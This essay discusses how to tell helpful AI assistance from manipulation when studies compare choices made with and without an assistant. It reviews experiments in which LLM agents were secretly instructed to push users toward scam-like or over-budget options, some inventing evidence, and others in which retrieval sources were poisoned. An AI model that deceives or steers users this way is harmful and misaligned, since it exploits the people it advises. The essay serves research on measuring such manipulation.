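# Telling helpful AI assistance from harmful steering when comparing assisted and unassisted decisions

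## Why a difference in choices does not show manipulation

To find out how an AI assistant affects human decisions, researchers usually compare two groups of people facing the same choice. In the assisted condition, people choose with the help of the assistant, which is now mostly a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate new text. In the unassisted condition, people choose without the assistant. Their choices are the baseline against which researchers compare the assisted choices. A search engine or a neutral assistant can also provide the baseline, and it is debatable what a choice made alone represents.

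If people are randomly assigned to decide with or without an assistant, and the two groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant influenced someone. It may have given people a fact they lacked, helping them choose better by their own aims. Or it may have pushed them towards a product whose maker pays the operator (the company that deploys the assistant and writes its instructions). Either would make the groups' choices differ, so we can't tell from the difference alone which one happened.

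In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after a conversation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because participants may have responded to manipulative tactics, to ordinary persuasion or to both.

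### Scaffolding, steering and manipulation

Help with thinking is called scaffolding, a term from research on teaching. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) used the term for the help an adult gives a child with a task the child could not manage alone. The adult handles the parts that are still too hard so that the child can concentrate on the rest. In education, scaffolding usually also means that the adult withdraws this support once the child can do without it. For an AI assistant, it means support that helps a person reason or act better by that person's own aims.

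In scaffolding, the tutor supplies some of the direction. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces a list of six things a tutor does, taken from a 1990 book by the psychologist Barbara Rogoff. The tutor interests the child in the task "as it is defined by the tutor", reduces the number of steps, and uses motivation and direction to keep the child going. The tutor also points out where the child's work departs from the ideal, limits frustration and risk, and demonstrates an idealised version of the act. An observer who coded every directive remark as pressure would therefore rate a very good tutor poorly.

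Steering is influence that pushes a person towards an option the assistant or its operator chose in advance, regardless of what suits that person. A mortgage assistant that recommends a fixed rate to a client on a tight budget and a variable rate to a client who is about to sell strongly guides both, but it bases its advice on their situations. An assistant that recommends the fixed rate to both because the bank earns more on it is steering. Either assistant may well lead clients to choose differently than they would have alone.

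Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. If a saleswoman tells customers that she earns commission on one brand, and then gives them true and relevant reasons to buy it, she is steering them but, on most accounts, not manipulating them.

Discussions of scaffolding mostly assume that the support serves its user. *Hostile Scaffolding* (Timms and Spurrett, 2021) argues that some of it does the reverse, using electronic gambling machines and casino management systems as examples. Timms and Spurrett define hostile scaffolding as support that relies on the same human capacity to use external structure as the benign kind, but undermines or exploits the user and serves somebody else's interests. They add that when people hand over a large part of their thinking to the support, the exploitation extends to the thinking itself. *Introduction* (Spurrett, Colombetti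 and Sutton, 2025) opens a collection of papers on such cases. When comparing choices, one would expect both good and hostile scaffolding to produce heavy reliance on an assistant and a large effect on what people do, so neither finding is enough to tell them apart.

Economists have also concluded that a change in choices does not by itself show manipulation. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023) reserves the word "manipulation" for changes in behaviour that harm the user, since a platform that changes her behaviour may be directing her towards better products. It therefore treats as insufficient the argument that firms will exploit people because people depart from rationality in regular ways that firms can learn from data. In a later version of the model, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, a platform offers products one at a time to a user who learns their quality slowly.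 Some products have a "glossiness" that makes them look better than they are, and AI tools allow the platform to learn which ones. These tools leave consumers better off if the gloss wears off quickly but worse off if it lasts, in which case a larger range of products gives the platform more room to push glossy goods of low quality. A count of changed purchases does not measure how long the gloss lasts, so it cannot show whether consumers were helped or harmed.

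### What each account of manipulation requires a study to observe

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so investigators will examine different things depending on which account they use.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decision, typically through a weakness in how the person decides. A study that relies on this account needs evidence that the aim or means of the influence was concealed, and that people were unaware of it when they chose. The operator's instructions can provide evidence of concealment. Interviews provide only partial evidence of unawareness, since people may fail to notice an influence or may claim afterwards to have seen through it.

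Concealment is an imperfect test for manipulation. A guilt trip can be obvious to its target and still seem manipulative, and a concealed aim need not be bad. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the morality of the incentives that an assistant hides. If one assistant has secret instructions to promote vaccination and another to promote a useless supplement, a study that records only concealment will score them the same.

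According to Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to produce a faulty state of mind: a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much weight on a minor consideration. To apply this account, the investigator has to examine what people believe and feel about the options after the conversation and check it against the facts. Suppose two people drop a cheap insurance policy for an expensive one. The first switches because the assistant invented an offer that expires tonight. The second switches because she lives beside a river and learned that the cheap policy excludes floods. They made the same choice, so the investigator can only tell the two cases apart by looking at their reasons. Noggle's account also depends on what the influencer considers faulty, so someone who passes on an honest mistake has not manipulated anyone. It is doubtful whether an LLM has a view in this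 sense, so a researcher will usually have to rely on what the operator asked for and how the model behaves across many cases.

According to Michael Klenk, a manipulator wants a particular effect and picks whatever method brings it about, without caring whether the method shows the person any reasons. This indifference is a property of the assistant, so an investigator could in principle test for it without participants, by reversing the facts of the case and checking whether the advice reverses too. If an assistant recommends the same pension plan just as strongly whether or not the plan suits the client, its recommendation is evidently not based on reasons. Some readers will find it hard to accept that, on this account, an assistant can manipulate a client into the plan that happens to be best for her using only true statements, if it chose those statements because they would persuade her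 and they only happened to be true.

Akbulut and colleagues draw on all three accounts and distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always does harm as a process because it undermines a person's capacity to deliberate. It leads to a harmful outcome only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. They therefore measure propensity (how often the model uses manipulative cues, recognisable tactics such as false urgency) separately from efficacy. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. If that result holds more widely, researchers cannot reliably infer manipulation from even a good measurement of people's choices, or infer the effect on choices from how often the model used manipulative cues.

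The EU's AI Act also requires more than a changed decision. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their "ability to make an informed decision". The impairment must cause people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Comparing assisted and unassisted choices bears directly on one of these elements, whether people would have decided differently. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That is a fair contrast with their own approach, but it understates the impairment clause, which concerns the process.

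### Why useful advice has to change choices

A more basic reason not to treat change as a bad sign is that advice cannot improve a choice without changing it.

Suppose a person can take a sure 60 or gamble on an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so if she wants the highest expected payoff, she takes the 60. Then a friend who knows how the gamble will turn out offers her a free and accurate tip. Half the time, the tip is that the gamble will win, so she switches to it and collects 100. The other half, the tip is that it will lose, so she takes the 60 as before. Her expected payoff is now 80, the average of 100 and 60. The gain of 20 comes entirely from the cases in which the tip changed her choice.

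The general formula has the same shape. Write *a₀* for the choice a person would make without advice, *a(s)* for the choice after advice *s*, and *U(a | s)* for the expected payoff of an option given what the advice reveals. The value of the advice is then

Σ P(*s*) × [*U*(*a(s)* | *s*) − *U*(*a₀* | *s*)],

a sum over all the advice the person might receive. Wherever *a(s)* is the same as *a₀*, the bracket is zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never lower the expected payoff of someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the best option, and that it raises the payoff only if some possible result would change her choice. The theorem concerns averages before the evidence comes in. An accurate but imperfect tip can still lead to a bad result on a given day. Advice that changes nothing may also be welcome for other reasons, such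 as peace of mind or something learned for next time.

None of this makes change a good sign. Suppose the person follows whatever tip she gets, and let the quality of the tips vary.

| Tip | Share of choices that change | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60 |
| Always right | half | 80 |
| Right half the time, by luck | half | 55 |
| Always wrong | half | 30 |
| "Take the gamble", every time | all | 50 |

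A researcher who records only what people chose can't tell the three middle rows apart, because in each of them half the people switch and half end up with the gamble. Yet the payoff ranges from 80 down to 30, and 30 is well below what they would have got with no tip. If a tip is right with probability *q*, whichever way the gamble turns out, the expected payoff is 30 + 50*q*, so following the tips beats ignoring them only when they are right more than 60% of the time. The last row is the plainest case of steering, since it changes every choice and lowers the average payoff by 10.

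The rows differ in decision quality, which is how good a choice is by a stated standard, regardless of whether the choice changed. The example has a ready standard because the payoffs are known. For most decisions that people bring to an assistant, somebody has to choose a standard and defend it.

### How far a shift counts as evidence

An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. If it is about equally probable under both, it gives little reason to prefer either.

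In a hypothetical example, an investigator starts with a 50% probability that an assistant has no effect on choices, 40% that it helps, and 10% that it manipulates. She expects to see a clear shift in choices 5% of the time if the assistant has no effect (by chance), 80% of the time if it helps, and 90% of the time if it manipulates. If she observes a clear shift, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of no effect to about 6% and raises the probability of help to 74% and manipulation to 21%. The shift is therefore strong evidence that the assistant influenced choices, but it is very weak evidence about the kind of influence, since help was four times as probable as manipulation before the study and is still about 3.6 times as probable afterwards.

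An unexplained shift in choices is a good reason to investigate. In the same calculation, it raises the probability of manipulation from 10% to 21%, and a one-in-five chance justifies looking further before there is proof when a system advises millions of people on loans or medicines. It also seems reasonable to expect the operator to explain the shift, since the operator has the instructions and conversation logs and outsiders usually do not. I think most people who sound the alarm about changed choices mean only that the shift should be investigated and explained, and to that extent they are right. It is a mistake, though, to conclude from the shift alone that the system manipulated people.

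The investigator needs an observation that would be surprising if the assistant were helping. Suppose she finds that the advice stays the same when the client's needs are reversed, and judges this 14 times as probable under manipulation as under help. If the odds were 3.6 to 1 for help before this finding, they are about 4 to 1 for manipulation after it.

Some studies are designed so that a shift in choices can help distinguish harmful steering from helpful advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book through either a search engine or an LLM agent. Unknown to the participants, the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books could not have suited readers better on the whole than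 the rest did, so a large increase in choices of those books under promotion is hard to explain as good advice. In *The Illusion of Choice*, the researchers corrupted an assistant that answers from retrieved documents by planting poisoned sources and instructing the model to reframe the evidence. Human accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points, and because the task had a known right answer, this shift could be identified as harmful.

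UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. That difference alone could mean that the summaries brought out merits that readers of the full reviews had missed. The researchers attribute it to bias because the summaries framed the products more positively than the reviews did, which can be checked by comparing the texts, without any purchase data. Even then, "manipulation" may be the wrong word, since the result could occur without anyone wanting the extra sales.

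### Equal totals and opposite shifts

Similar choices in two groups also don't show that the assistant had no effect. Suppose 100 people without an assistant and 100 people with one both split evenly between plan A and plan B. The assistant may still have moved 20 people from A to B and another 20 from B to A. This would do a great deal of good if all 40 ended up with the plan that was better for them, and a great deal of harm if they all ended up with the worse one. The totals would be the same in either case, and also if the assistant had changed no one's choice.

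An experiment on deliberately manipulative chatbots comes close to this pattern. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three hypothetical scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers had written to be the best. In the financial tasks, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but recurring fees. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

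The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help for the user's benefit. The manipulative agent had a secret target among the harmful options and a scoring scheme that gave it 100 points if the user came to favour the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same scheme and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that shifted. The totals are sums of the published figures.

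| Decisions that changed (%) | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-enhanced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, beneficial shift | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Financial, harmful shift | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Financial, total | 60.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Emotional, beneficial shift | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Emotional, harmful shift | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional, total | 41.0 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

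In the financial tasks, the totals for the neutral and the manipulative agent differ by less than seven points. If the decisions are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The direction of the changes differed much more. With the neutral agent, beneficial changes slightly outnumbered harmful ones, while with the manipulative agent, harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones by more than eleven to one. The emotional tasks fit this pattern less well, since their totals are 13 points apart, but no one could tell from those totals alone which agent was working against its users.

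These figures depend on how the researchers sorted the decisions. They compared the option or options that a person rated highest before and after, and classed each decision as a beneficial shift, a harmful shift, an unchanged choice that included the best option, or an unchanged harmful choice. The categories do not overlap in the results. The 40 people in the neutral financial group made three decisions each, and the percentages convert to 38, 34, 20 and 28 decisions, which add up to the total of 120. The counts for the manipulative agent also add up to its total of 114. A move from one harmful option to another counts as a harmful shift, so the 61.4% is larger than the share of decisions in which the agent talked someone out of the best option.

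The abstract of the paper's first version gives different figures for harmful financial shifts than the body does. Its figures are 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one, which correspond to 43 of 120 decisions and 71 of 114, while the body has 34 and 70. The body's figures are the ones to use because they add up to 100% with the other three categories and match the supplementary table of statistical tests. With 43 harmful shifts, the neutral group would have nine decisions too many. A change in how tied ratings were treated might explain the gap, but that is a guess. Sabour and colleagues replaced the percentages with odds ratios in a revised abstract, and report that the manipulative agent multiplied the odds of rating the secret target above the best option by 5.24 in the financial tasks.

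The harmful shifts in choices show damage by the researchers' standard, and the random assignment shows that the agent's instructions caused it. Calling it manipulation depends on those instructions. The agent had a concealed goal, which fits the hidden-influence account, and a scoring scheme that rewarded the effect regardless of reasons, which is close to a textbook case of Klenk's carelessness. In the financial tasks, only 13.2% of participants with the manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and 86.8% found it helpful. Noggle's account is harder to apply because the ratings record what people preferred, not what they had come to believe about the products. The strategy-enhanced agent did make up evidence in 3.9% of its replies in the financial tasks, and those replies would be a natural place to look for false beliefs. An investigator studying a commercial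 assistant can observe the shifts in choices but usually has no access to the instructions.

Manipulation can also keep people from changing a choice. Suppose someone about to cancel a subscription asks an assistant how to do it, and she stays because the assistant warns her that she would lose benefits that do not exist. A record of her choices before and after shows no change. Sabour and colleagues believe that something similar happened in their emotional tasks, where they report that people kept harmful choices 29.9% of the time, against 12.6% in the financial tasks. Their supplementary tables contradict this, giving those figures as the shares of decisions in which people kept the *best* option. The shares for harmful options are 20.2% in the emotional tasks and 23.9% in the financial ones. The ratings are consistent with the tables, since people in the emotional tasks rated the best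 option higher from the start. The more relevant comparison is between agents, and by the same tables people in the emotional tasks kept a harmful choice about as often with the manipulative agent (20.7%) as with the neutral one (21.4%). A count of changes could still miss manipulation that keeps people from changing their minds, but this experiment is poor evidence that such manipulation occurred.

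More than a quarter of the financial decisions people made with the neutral agent shifted in a harmful direction, although nobody had given that agent a hidden goal. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the underlying model may have played a part. People may also have rated the options differently the second time, after an hour of hypothetical shopping. The experiment had no group without an agent, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

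## Choosing the baseline for the comparison

Even if Sabour and colleagues had included a group without an agent, its ratings would not have shown what the participants really wanted, because a choice a person makes alone depends partly on things that have little to do with her aims. A departure from that choice is therefore not necessarily interference.

### What people choose when they decide alone

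Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of people give a different answer when asked the same question twice. They note that survey researchers have found this for at least 75 years, even when nothing relevant has changed and people do not remember the first time. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer in two interviews six months apart, when about 30% could have done so by chance. Some of those people had probably changed their opinion between interviews, but that can hardly explain what Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Their respondents chose between two profiles, such as two political candidates, and picked the same profile only about 75% of the time when the pair came up again moments later.

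The noise is worst in close decisions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make the repeats harder to notice. In the larger of their two studies (52 people analysed), people departed from their usual choice 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 12% to 14% of the time when opinion was divided. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), which is close to the survey figure. Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over their unusual answers.

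The way a researcher asks about preferences also matters. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. A researcher would get opposite answers about which bet these people preferred, depending on the question. Slovic warns against assuming that the choice shows the true preference and the price is a mistake.

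Defaults raise the same difficulty. If a firm enrols an employee in a pension plan unless she objects, she may well stay in it, though she might never have signed up herself. If the unassisted group in a study uses a form with one box already ticked, the baseline partly reflects the form designer's decision.

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book on this idea, also called *The Construction of Preference*. Researchers still dispute how far the idea extends. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that people can settle on a preference with practice. Jenke and King argue that unstable answers are due neither to nonexistent preferences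 nor to flawed measures. Preferences formed while deciding may be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that shifts in preference during a decision had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

If people partly form their preferences while deciding, a choice that differs from the unassisted one is not necessarily further from what they want. But they may form those preferences from whatever the assistant shows them, which gives an operator more room to steer them than if they had arrived with settled views. The unassisted choice is useful only as an estimate of what would have happened without the assistant.

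### What each baseline can show

A comparison with people who decide alone measures the whole effect of having the assistant, including the facts it supplies, the extra time people spend on the question and any push towards an option. It is the right comparison for finding out what access to the assistant will change for people who would otherwise have no help, but often people would have had some. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help, and tested what they learned about US crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help but not substantially more than Google users, although they understood the content they had researched better. Without the Google group, a reader could have credited the chatbot with a benefit that mostly came from looking things up.

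Static facts are a stricter baseline. If the comparison group reads the same information that the assistant draws on, any effect comes from the conversation, including what the assistant selects and emphasizes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher used this baseline in a study of California's November 2024 referendums. Some voters used BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, and others used a digital version of the guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with a model to fixed messages written by a model, which separates the effect of the exchange from that of a one-way AI text. The baseline represents informed choice only if its facts are balanced. The information cards in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments were one-sided, so they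 serve a different purpose.

Web search is a natural baseline when people would otherwise look the answer up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research political questions with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on four topics, researched two of those topics, chosen at random, and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

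Research raised belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The study might not have detected it if the chatbots were about a third less effective than search, or 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues support their conclusion by saying that the interval contains the range of differences they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But to establish equivalence, the interval should lie inside that range, so "no clear difference" is a safer summary than "the same".

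The study also measured political views, and the choice of baseline affects how to interpret the results. People who researched a topic with a chatbot moved towards progressive views on it, but people who used a search engine moved in the same direction by about the same amount. The shift can therefore be explained without a bias specific to chatbots. If the study had compared chatbot users only with people who did no research, the shift would have looked like evidence of political steering, since some researchers suspect that chatbots lean progressive. Search is becoming harder to use as a baseline because most search engines now put AI-written summaries above the results. A researcher who wants a baseline without AI has to switch these off, or at least record who read them.

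A human adviser is the baseline for deciding whether an assistant should replace or supplement the advice people get now. There is more evidence on human opponents than on human advisers. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite an experiment with short online debates in which an AI that knew its opponents' sociodemographic profiles persuaded them more often than human debaters did. Unlike a debater, who is trying to win, an adviser is supposed to help, but human advisers may also earn commissions. If an assistant steers its clients as much as a broker on commission does, a comparison between the two will find no difference, and an operator could present that result as evidence that the assistant is harmless.

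When the baseline is a balanced assistant, both groups talk to an AI, and the only difference is what the researcher has added to one of the assistants. Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent as this baseline. Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o with default instructions in a second trial, with 1,711 participants, and compared it with versions instructed to persuade people or to support what they already believed. The versions did not differ clearly in their effect on belief in true and false statements. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so pushes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

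The weakness of this baseline is that the researcher has to establish that the assistant is balanced. Neutral instructions do not remove a bias that the model acquired in training, and a bias that both assistants share will not show up in a comparison between them. The comparison also cannot measure the overall effect of talking to an AI. All four groups in Rahman and colleagues' experiment ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% when it did not. The 24-point gap is an effect of the personal arguments, but we cannot tell how much of the 35.0% is due to talking to an AI, because we don't know how many people would have changed their ranking without one.

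### Separate groups, or two answers from each person

A researcher can give the assistant to one group and withhold it from another, or observe the same people with and without it. Separate groups have to be large because people differ so much. Comparing each person's decisions with and without the assistant removes those differences, so a smaller sample is enough, but the first decision may influence the second.

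When the same people decide both with and without the assistant, they know the task and the options by the second round, so they may choose better because of practice or worse because they are bored. Sabour and colleagues found weak evidence (P = 0.06) that people in their emotional tasks were somewhat more likely to make a harmful shift in the later scenarios. The usual remedy is to start half the people with the assistant and half without, and to average the results. This works only if the first round affects the second equally in both orders. It often doesn't, because people who start with the assistant can carry its facts and arguments into the unassisted round, while people who start alone have nothing comparable to carry over. Luettgau and colleagues reduced the problem by using different topics for the researched and unresearched answers. That is harder to do with a decision such as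 choosing a mortgage, where what someone learns about one case applies to the next.

Researchers often ask for an initial answer, provide the assistant and then ask again. This shows whose answers changed, but the first answer can act as an anchor. People who have committed to an answer tend to look for reasons that support it, and reopening a finished decision takes effort.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured this effect with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. Those who answered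 first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of the cases in which they had initially disagreed with the AI.

These figures give two quite different estimates of the AI's influence. Of the 70 revisions, 65 brought the radiologist into agreement with the AI and 5 did the opposite, which raised the rate of agreement by about half a percentage point. The provisional diagnoses also provide an unassisted baseline for the group that saw the AI's assessment from the start. They matched the AI on roughly 88.5% of findings, while that group's diagnoses matched it on 91%, so by this comparison the AI raised agreement by about two and a half points, several times the first estimate. The ratio is uncertain because the groups were small and the margins of error are wide, but I would not trust a count of revisions to measure how much an AI influences people who see its answer straight away.

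Answering before seeing the AI's advice made people resist good advice as well as bad. Fogliato and colleagues compared radiologists on the findings where they expected the most agreement. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first were right 66% of the time and the others 62%. When the AI was right, those who had answered first were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. These differences aren't large, and earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results, including one by Fogliato and others that found no anchoring. A study should probably ask for a first answer if people normally form an opinion before consulting the assistant. If they normally ask the assistant first, requiring an answer beforehand is likely to understate its influence.

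Asking twice also makes the purpose of a study easy to guess. Someone who ranks three stocks, hears an AI argue for a particular order and then ranks them again can see what the researchers are measuring. She may change her ranking to oblige them, or keep it to show her independence. Rahman and colleagues instructed their AI to remind participants that the decision was theirs and never to ask for a new ranking, but the second ranking task still suggests one. Their comparison between versions of the AI is more reliable, because every group went through the same sequence. The lead radiologist had told the radiologists beforehand that the study was about fitting AI into their decisions, so they didn't have to guess.

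A researcher can measure the effect of giving a first answer by asking only half of each group for one. If the assistant moves final choices by 15 points among people who did not give a first answer and by 5 among people who did, giving a first answer suppresses most of the assistant's effect. The researcher can also hide the decision of interest among several others and ask people at the end what they thought the study was about.

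### What random assignment can show

Random assignment can show that the assistant made a difference, because it makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why it doesn't also show the effect of what the assistant said. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll, both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Random assignment determined which chatbot they got, but they helped determine how rude it became. If people who had ruder conversations later trust democratic institutions less, that may be because people like the troll trusted those institutions less to begin with.

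The same applies to steering. Suppose an assistant flatters some users, and those users buy more. The assistant may have flattered them because they sounded keen to buy, in which case they might have bought as much without the flattery. To find the effect of flattery, the researcher has to randomly assign people an assistant that flatters or one that does not. Even then, random assignment identifies only the effect of being given the flattering assistant.

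Random assignment also does not show how many individuals the assistant affected. Suppose 60% of the unassisted group and 70% of the assisted group choose option A, and both groups are large enough for us to ignore chance. The researcher sees what each person chooses either alone or with the assistant, but not both.

Take 100 people, and let *x* be the number who would choose A alone but B with the assistant. Of the 60 who would choose A alone, 60 − *x* would also choose it with the assistant. For 70 people to choose A with the assistant, another 10 + *x* must be people who would have chosen B alone. The number whose choice depends on the assistant is therefore

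*x* + (10 + *x*) = 10 + 2*x*.

Since *x* cannot be negative, at least 10 people are affected. The 10 + *x* people who switch to A all come from the 40 who would choose B without assistance. So *x* is at most 30, and at most 70 people are affected.

| People in 100 | Fewest affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A either way | 60 | 30 |
| Choose A only with the assistant | 10 | 40 |
| Choose A only without it | 0 | 30 |
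| Choose B either way | 30 | 0 |
| Choice depends on the assistant | 10 | 70 |

For any two shares *p₀* and *p₁*, the lower bound is the difference between them, and the upper bound is the smaller of *p₀* + *p₁* and 2 − *p₀* − *p₁*. A larger sample makes the 60% and 70% estimates more precise, but it does not bring the bounds closer together.

If we assume the assistant never moves anyone from A to B, *x* is zero and the share affected is exactly 10%. That may be reasonable for an assistant that recommends A to everyone, provided nobody rejects A because of the pressure. It is a bad assumption for an assistant that tailors its advice to each person, because that assistant should move some people to A and others to B.

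Data on the people's characteristics can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the 100 are on a tight budget. With the assistant, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 80% in that half and falls from 70% to 60% in the rest. The overall shares are still 60% and 70%, but the assistant must have affected at least 30% of those on a tight budget and 10% of the others. That is 20% of everyone, twice the earlier minimum.

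### Why counting changed minds does not settle it

Even with two answers from each person, a researcher can't measure an assistant's effect just by counting who changed, because people also change their answers without help. Suppose 30% of people give a different answer after talking to an assistant. In another group, people answer twice with the same delay but no assistant, and 20% change their answers. This 20% is the retest rate. It would be wrong to report that the assistant changed 30% of people's minds, because about 20% would have given a different answer anyway.

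Subtracting the retest rate leaves 10 points. This is how much the assistant raised the rate of change, but the share of people it influenced may be larger. Some of the 20 people in 100 who would have changed their answer without the assistant may have kept it because the assistant gave them a reason to. These people were influenced, but they look the same as people the assistant didn't affect. For each person it kept from changing, it must have made someone else change to bring the total up to 30. If it kept all 20 from changing, it caused all 30 observed changes and so determined the second answers of 50 people. When there are two options, the share influenced therefore lies between 10% and 50%, and the subtraction gives only the minimum.

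Subtracting the retest rate can even give a negative result for a helpful assistant. Clayton and colleagues model noisy choices by assuming that each person has a real preference but sometimes reports the opposite. If 15% of answers are such errors, two unassisted answers will differ 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), which fits the 75% agreement they found. If an assistant then helps everyone see clearly what they prefer, so that the second answer is always right, only the 15% whose first answer was wrong will change their answer. Subtracting the 25.5% retest rate from this 15% gives −10.5 points, even though the assistant corrected the 15% of second answers that would have been wrong without it.

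In this model, the same noise makes a difference between groups look smaller than it is. If the true shares preferring A are 60% and 70% and both groups err 15% of the time, the researcher observes 57% and 64%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

The retest rate has to come from the same decision and a similar group of people. In the kidney study, it would be about 2% or less for the easy pairs and many times that for the hard ones, so a figure taken from another study could be badly wrong. The delay between the two answers also matters. After a few minutes, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, and after several months their circumstances may have changed.

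### When people decide for themselves whether to use AI

Operators and journalists often have only records of what users and non-users of an assistant chose, rather than experimental data. The two groups differ in ways that may affect their choices.

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing an energy tariff. Half of them enjoy comparing prices, and 70% of these pick the cheapest tariff, compared with 30% of the other half. These rates are the same whether or not people use AI. If 80% of the keen comparers use an assistant but only 20% of the rest do, 310 of the 500 users choose the cheapest tariff (280 keen comparers and 30 others), or 62%. Among the 500 non-users, 190 do, or 38%. The assistant appears to raise the share by 24 points, although it has no effect on anyone's choice.

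If the researcher knew who enjoyed comparing prices, she could compare users with non-users within each half, and the gap would disappear. In practice, the traits that lead people to use AI are hard to list and even harder to measure. Some people may use it because they are stuck on a difficult decision, which would make users look worse, while others may use it because they are well organised.

Selection can also distort reports of how useful an assistant is. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that gives voting advice and found that people who often used chatbots, and people with positive attitudes to AI, reported larger gains in knowledge. If the same people are more likely to choose such a chatbot in daily life, its users will give it better reviews than the general public would. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues after the 2024 UK election, 87% of those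 who had used chatbots for political information called them accurate. Because these people had chosen to use chatbots, we can infer little from their answers about other voters.

Self-selection can also bias a randomised experiment if the researcher offers the assistant to one group, only some of them use it, and the researcher compares those users with everyone else. The safe comparison is between everyone who was offered the assistant and everyone who was not, even though the non-users dilute the effect. An operator introducing a new assistant could get a fair comparison with little extra effort by giving it to a random half of its customers first.

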